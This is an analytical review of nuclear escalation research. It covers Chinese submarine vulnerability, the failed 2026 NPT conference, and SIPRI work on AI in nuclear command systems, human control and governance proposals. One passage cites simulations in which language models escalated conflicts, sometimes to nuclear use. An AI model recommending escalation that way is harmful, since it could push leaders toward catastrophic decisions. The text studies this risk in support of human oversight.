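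The nuclear danger comes mainly from China's six ballistic missile submarines. A state puts nuclear missiles on submarines so that it can retaliate even if an attack destroys its forces on land. China's submarines use a base on Hainan Island and must reach the open Pacific through narrow straits in the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines to Indonesia and Malaysia. The United States and its allies watch these straits closely, and China's submarines are noisier than American or Russian ones. China's newer JL-3 missile could hit the western United States from waters off northern China, but a submarine sailing there from Hainan would still pass close to American allies. Surface ships, aircraft and possibly attack submarines therefore escort the missile submarines.

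In a war over Taiwan, American forces might hunt Chinese attack submarines to protect their own ships. The same aircraft and sonar can find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and an attack submarine the Americans sink might have been escorting one. Chinese leaders would then have to judge whether the United States was fighting a conventional naval war or preparing for a nuclear strike by destroying their ability to retaliate. If they believed a nuclear strike was coming, they might threaten or use nuclear weapons while they still could.

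Erästö and colleagues support this account with an inventory of submarines and anti-submarine forces, national strategy documents and reported incidents. They count 69 Chinese attack submarines, the largest such fleet in the world, compared with 38 American and 25 Japanese ones in the region. One of the Chinese submarines can carry nuclear missiles, and North Korea claims to have armed some of its diesel submarines with nuclear weapons, so a submarine that a pursuing crew believes is conventional may be carrying nuclear weapons.

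Since 2021 the United States has complained of a coordinated Chinese campaign of risky intercepts, many of them against anti-submarine aircraft. The study treats China's concern for its missile submarines as a likely cause of past incidents. This is plausible, although China also objects to foreign surveillance near its coast for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

China's buildup on land may have weakened the mechanism since 2024. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields, so losing a submarine would remove a smaller part of its ability to retaliate. Nuclear use could also happen without a misunderstanding at sea. The Pentagon judged that China would probably consider it if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

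Erästö and colleagues recommend more naval hotlines, wider use of advance notifications, regular reporting on exercises and more exchange of information. They also want officials to consider how their own defensive measures look to the other side. These steps suit aircraft and surface ships better than submarines, whose crews would give up their main advantage by reporting their positions. The steps also would not limit the anti-submarine forces that threaten China's missile submarines. Erästö and colleagues present them only as initial steps.

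The study received Australian funding, and Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The study still reports objections to that plan. China sees AUKUS as preparation for combat, while Malaysia and Indonesia fear it will feed an arms race.

Both studies develop the escalatory pathway in Wan's 2019 framework, and Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, later considered such dangers together.

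### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT review conference in New York ended on May 22, 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without one, but this time the president did not submit the final draft, acknowledging that it lacked the necessary support. Many accounts blamed a dispute over a reference to Iran.

In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) considers that explanation too narrow. He argues that the draft was already modest because diplomats had tried to cover over deep disagreements on many issues, and that even with agreed wording on Iran, it would not have dealt with the main nuclear dangers. The conference met during a fragile ceasefire between Iran and the United States, a year after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, an attack Wan calls a violation of international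 law. In its final week, Russia and Belarus began large exercises involving Russian nuclear forces. New START had expired in February, leaving no formal limits on the two largest arsenals.

The earlier failures partly support his argument. The 2015 conference broke down over the proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to language about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its forces had occupied. Three different disputes with the same result suggest a deeper problem. But part of that problem may be procedural. The parties adopt the final document by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that nearly everyone else accepts. Wan did see useful discussion of risk reduction, artificial intelligence and how nuclear weapon states report on their disarmament.

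Wan notes that no state has left the treaty since North Korea, but he sees a risk that it could become irrelevant. He proposes that the nuclear-armed states first rebuild some trust, and he is encouraged by reports that the five recognized by the treaty talked directly in New York. He also wants states without nuclear weapons to reduce risks in their own regions by examining how rivals see them and where conventional and nuclear forces might become entangled. His main example is the Nordic countries, which are investing heavily in advanced conventional weapons. Third, he proposes that governments discuss cyber weapons, satellites and precision missiles together instead of in separate forums, which he hopes could eventually help revive arms control.

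The regional proposal continues the argument of *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Its advantage is that a few governments can start without waiting for the treaty's 190 parties. They can decide, for example, where to base long-range missiles and how to announce exercises, but they have much less influence over Russian or American nuclear plans.

Haggag put more weight on disarmament. In SIPRI's press release he called the failed conference another blow to the treaty's "grand bargain" of non-proliferation in return for disarmament. He expected new weapons and the lack of a successor to New START to weaken the treaty's legitimacy further. Wan shares these concerns, but most of his immediate proposals aim to build trust and reduce risk. If Haggag is right about the main grievance, those measures could make a nuclear war less likely and still leave many non-nuclear states convinced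 that the nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise to disarm.

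## Research on artificial intelligence and nuclear escalation, 2025 and 2026

Wan saw useful discussion of artificial intelligence (AI), among other subjects, at the 2026 review conference. He had been writing about AI since 2025 with colleagues at SIPRI, in a project funded by the German foreign ministry. Fei Su, who studies East Asian security, is the first author of the project's two main publications. Vladislav Chernavskikh, a research assistant in Wan's programme, worked on both. Lora Saalman, an associate senior fellow at SIPRI with a doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked on the second.

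In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan found in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no international framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear systems. Governments had raised the subject only within wider talks on military AI or on nuclear weapons. Almost everything they had agreed on concerned human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use, though definitions of it varied.

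Su and colleagues asked whether general rules for military AI could fill the gap. They compared five documents, including a Chinese position paper from 2021, an American-led declaration from 2023 and the texts of the first two summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). Some of the rules are hard to apply to nuclear weapons. For example, the documents call for military AI to comply with international law, but the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that any use of nuclear weapons could ever comply with the laws of war. Governments could share test results for an ordinary military system with many partners, but the NPT limits what they may share about a nuclear one.

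Su and colleagues proposed two tiers of rules. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit themselves to human control. They would then identify the systems in which AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each, which they could revise as the technology changed. The first tier is achievable because it requires little of the states. The second would be hard to verify, as the paper acknowledges, because new software does not change how a missile or a radar looks from outside, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let inspectors examine the code.

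### Three routes to nuclear risk

Su, Wan and colleagues published the project's longer report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, in October 2025. They drew on official statements, policy documents and scholarship, some of it in Chinese and Russian, and ran no experiments. The report therefore describes what governments and analysts expect of AI, much of which has not happened.

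One way AI could contribute to nuclear escalation is through its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where it could sort satellite and radar data, help choose targets and advise leaders on their options. Faster analysis might give a leader more time to think, but a system can also report an attack that is not happening. Su and colleagues cite the 1983 false alarm from Oko, a new and partly automated Soviet warning system. Stanislav Petrov, who handled the alarm, reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only the five missiles Oko showed, and he reported a malfunction.

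Petrov's case illustrates what an officer can contribute, but it is no guide to how often a modern AI system would err, because Oko did not use AI in today's sense. Petrov drew on a general idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which was not among the signals Oko processed. An officer who has worked for years with a system that is nearly always right may be slower to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Su and colleagues worry that leaders could mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment. It can also be hard to work out why an AI system reached a conclusion, especially in the few minutes available.

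Governments also fear missing a real attack. A state that expects a stealthy attack may automate more of its warning system to avoid missing it, and so become more exposed to false alarms.

Training is a further problem, because machine learning needs many examples and the world has had few nuclear crises. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by Chatham House (2025), adds that peacetime data may not resemble crisis data. Su and colleagues think this scarcity pushes developers toward large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from general text. They cite simulations in which such models escalated conflicts, sometimes as far as nuclear use. The models in those simulations are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but better models still have few nuclear crises to learn from.

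The shortage of data matters less for detecting launches than for advising leaders, because states test missiles often and each test produces data. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes how AI might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor is faulty. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software to discard false missile tracks. Tools like these might have helped Petrov. But Agahi, too, distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which depends on the political and military situation.

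A second route starts with a state's fear that it will lose its ability to strike back, because AI could make its missile submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Researchers at Tsinghua wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American tracking of their mobile missiles. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expressed a similar fear about American submarines and recommended missiles that travel by road.

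A government with that fear may build more weapons or plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, and American officials think China may be adopting it. This part of the report is best read as a forecast, because Su and colleagues concede that nobody has directly tied AI to the warning systems such a policy needs. China also had reasons unrelated to AI to expand its arsenal, including American missile defenses.

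The paper's most vivid example has the same weakness. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near the country's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues mention the missile's AI guidance, citing a Pakistani research center, but Pakistan had so little time because the missile was fast and India borders Pakistan. The episode matters more because it gives Pakistan a reason to automate its own response.

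The third route involves non-nuclear weapons. AI can make drones, precision missiles and cyber operations more effective against nuclear forces and the systems that support them. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, covers this kind of danger. Because some of these weapons are cheap, states without nuclear weapons can use them too. Su and colleagues suggest that Japan, for example, might seek ways to disrupt Chinese or North Korean command systems if it lost confidence in American protection. That is speculation, but in 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. These attacks make the evidence for this route better than for the other two.

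### What human control means

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The text of the September 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul repeated this wording, and more than 60 countries endorsed it, including those three and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse the text. Two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

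The Biden–Xi wording is narrower than the 2022 promise. Under it, a person can make the final decision based on a warning, a list of targets and a recommendation that all came from machines. The 2022 promise seems to cover those earlier steps, since they inform the decision, but its sponsors have never fully explained which actions count as critical.

Su and colleagues found that governments understand human control differently. Some may mean a human "in the loop", which usually requires a person to approve each action, and others a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over other autonomous weapons. In talks on conventional weapons, Russia has objected to any discussion of degrees of human involvement. The commander of its missile forces said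 in 2024 that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later. India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because they fear it may imply that such a decision is legitimate. Officials raised this concern in closed meetings, according to Su and colleagues, and the United States left the sentence on nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The objection resembles the older complaint that risk reduction makes nuclear weapons more acceptable. A statement that AI must not launch nuclear weapons, and that this implies no approval of a human launch, would address much of the objection with few drawbacks.

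The researchers Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan make a different criticism, arguing that these commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without supporting benchmarks and rules. Su and colleagues largely agree. They want governments to discuss human control separately for each nuclear function, such as warning, targeting and advice to leaders, and outside the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons. They would then back the principle with testing standards, regular reviews and national rules for contractors.

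The proposal is more useful than another general declaration. A government might, for instance, require an officer to see the raw radar data as well as the computer's conclusion. Rivals would still have to trust that government to follow its own rule, so the proposal could do most good inside each state, where officials can check whether their own armed forces comply.

### Proposals for governments

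The report's boldest near-term proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call its system conventional. Su and colleagues present the ban as achievable because no such system is thought to be in operation. Yet Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an autonomous, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, so the ban would require one of the two largest nuclear powers to give up a weapon it has invested in. A ban that broad would also affect conventional drones that armed forces want to keep.

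Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, building on the Moscow–Washington hotline and a link for cyber incidents that the two governments agreed on in 2013. They think India and Pakistan could particularly benefit. If a drone strayed across the border, one side could tell the other that its software had failed, though the other would still have to decide whether to believe it. A hotline is cheap and commits neither side to anything, so it is the easiest of the proposals to adopt.

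Because states are unlikely to renounce useful technology, the report also recommends rules on behavior, modeled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. These models suit behavior that the other side can see, such as a drone approaching a warship. They work less well for another of the report's examples, the use of AI by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to find Chinese submarines in sonar data, because China has no way to observe software running on an American aircraft.

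The March paper described a separate forum for these talks on AI and nuclear weapons as potentially valuable, but the October paper called one unrealistic, given the distrust among nuclear-armed states and the wide differences in their technology. It instead recommended existing forums, mainly the REAIM summits and the working groups of CEND, where Wan had helped with talks on risk reduction. CEND includes states outside the NPT, and its informal discussions let officials speak frankly, though the March paper acknowledges that CEND is unlikely to reach a consensus. SIPRI held a similar, smaller discussion in September 2025, in which diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios of escalation involving military AI.

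### Escalation across domains

Wan's own paper of January 2026 treats AI as part of multidomain escalation, which is escalation through operations that combine land, sea and air with cyber, outer space and information. Wan argues that the newer domains are dangerous partly because governments have so little shared experience of them. For example, governments have not agreed when a cyber operation counts as an armed attack, and a series of small intrusions might together provoke a response that no single one would. The paper extends the escalatory pathway of his UNIDIR framework and his earlier work on cyber threats.

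Wan's main case is Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields across Russia with 117 AI-guided drones that cost at most a few thousand dollars each. Russian bombers had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine, so the attack had an obvious conventional purpose. But some of those bombers could also carry nuclear weapons, and Wan points out that Moscow had to judge whether Ukraine meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States or others in advance.

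The January paper estimates that the attack disabled 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers and cites Pravda.ru, a Russian news site. In *Multi-domain escalation risk*, a chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 annual risk report, Wan writes that the attack damaged more than 40 strategic bombers. He does not explain the difference. Even the higher figure would not support his statement that the attack "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces, because Russia keeps most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based and submarine-based missiles.

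Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though some Russian military bloggers called for it. This counts against the argument that broader nuclear doctrines make escalation more likely. In November 2024, Russia had revised its doctrine to allow nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that attacks with the support of a nuclear-armed state, and Ukraine arguably fits that description. Wan could reply that one case of restraint offers little reassurance, especially if Moscow had concluded that the West was behind the attack.

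The other case is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Mainstream broadcasters on both sides showed AI-generated content about captures of territory and successful strikes that had not happened. India's chief of defense staff said that the armed forces had spent 15 percent of their time countering false news. Wan writes that the disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict, and possibly a nuclear confrontation, but he gives no evidence that either government acted on a fabrication. The time spent countering false news is better documented, and losing it is serious in a crisis where officers may have less than a minute to assess a missile.

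Wan recommends five steps for the near term:

- Nuclear-armed states should explain what they now see as threats to strategic stability, after consulting their own ministries, companies and allies.
- Governments should work out how incidents in several domains might escalate, beginning with friendly states and later including rivals.
- They should update agreements on preventing and managing crises, as Norway and Russia did in 2021 when they extended their rules on incidents at sea to remotely operated deep-sea vehicles.
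- Regional forums should discuss cyber, maritime and other incidents together.
- Global institutions should follow new technology more systematically and involve the companies that develop it. The NPT could learn from the scientific advisers who serve the treaties on chemical weapons and on the prohibition of nuclear weapons.

The first step is the easiest to start because it needs no agreement with a rival. The second could backfire. Wan expects war games and joint exercises among allies to clarify their intentions to adversaries, but his 2019 framework listed limits on provocative exercises as one way to reduce risk. An exercise can reassure or alarm a rival depending on what the rival learns about its purpose, so governments would need to talk to rivals earlier than his sequence suggests.

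### The argument in 2026

In his chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, Wan calls the debate on AI and nuclear weapons too narrow. He considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications important but finds the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions arguably more worrying. The October report covered both issues, though it discussed human control mainly in relation to nuclear command.

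*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) gives Wan some support. It reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on applications such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. The department is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp see modest progress on human control and regard China's 2024 agreement with the United States as a valuable first step. Their account covers current American priorities, which could change as the United States modernizes its nuclear command systems.

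An incident that CNN reported in September 2026 closely fits Wan's concern. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot that spring to help write a report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then looked more closely at the report and discovered the error.

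In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary in The Intercept on CNN's story, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim goes far beyond what CNN described. Nobody boarded the ship, and a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting with China, let alone nuclear war. But the mistake arose in ordinary intelligence work, outside any nuclear command system, and people were in charge throughout.

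In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin argue that current AI could lead to nuclear war by reinforcing the blind spots in human thinking, accelerating escalation and flooding leaders with information. Peter W. Singer, in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), expects that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Slovic and Lin also describe bad decisions by people.

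If they are right, a promise that a human will make the final decision protects mainly against a machine that launches on its own, and does much less to help a tired, frightened president who is reading a false report. The 2022 commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States might help that president if it governed how officials check the information that reaches a leader. But in 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as quoted by Futurism, that as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in NC3.
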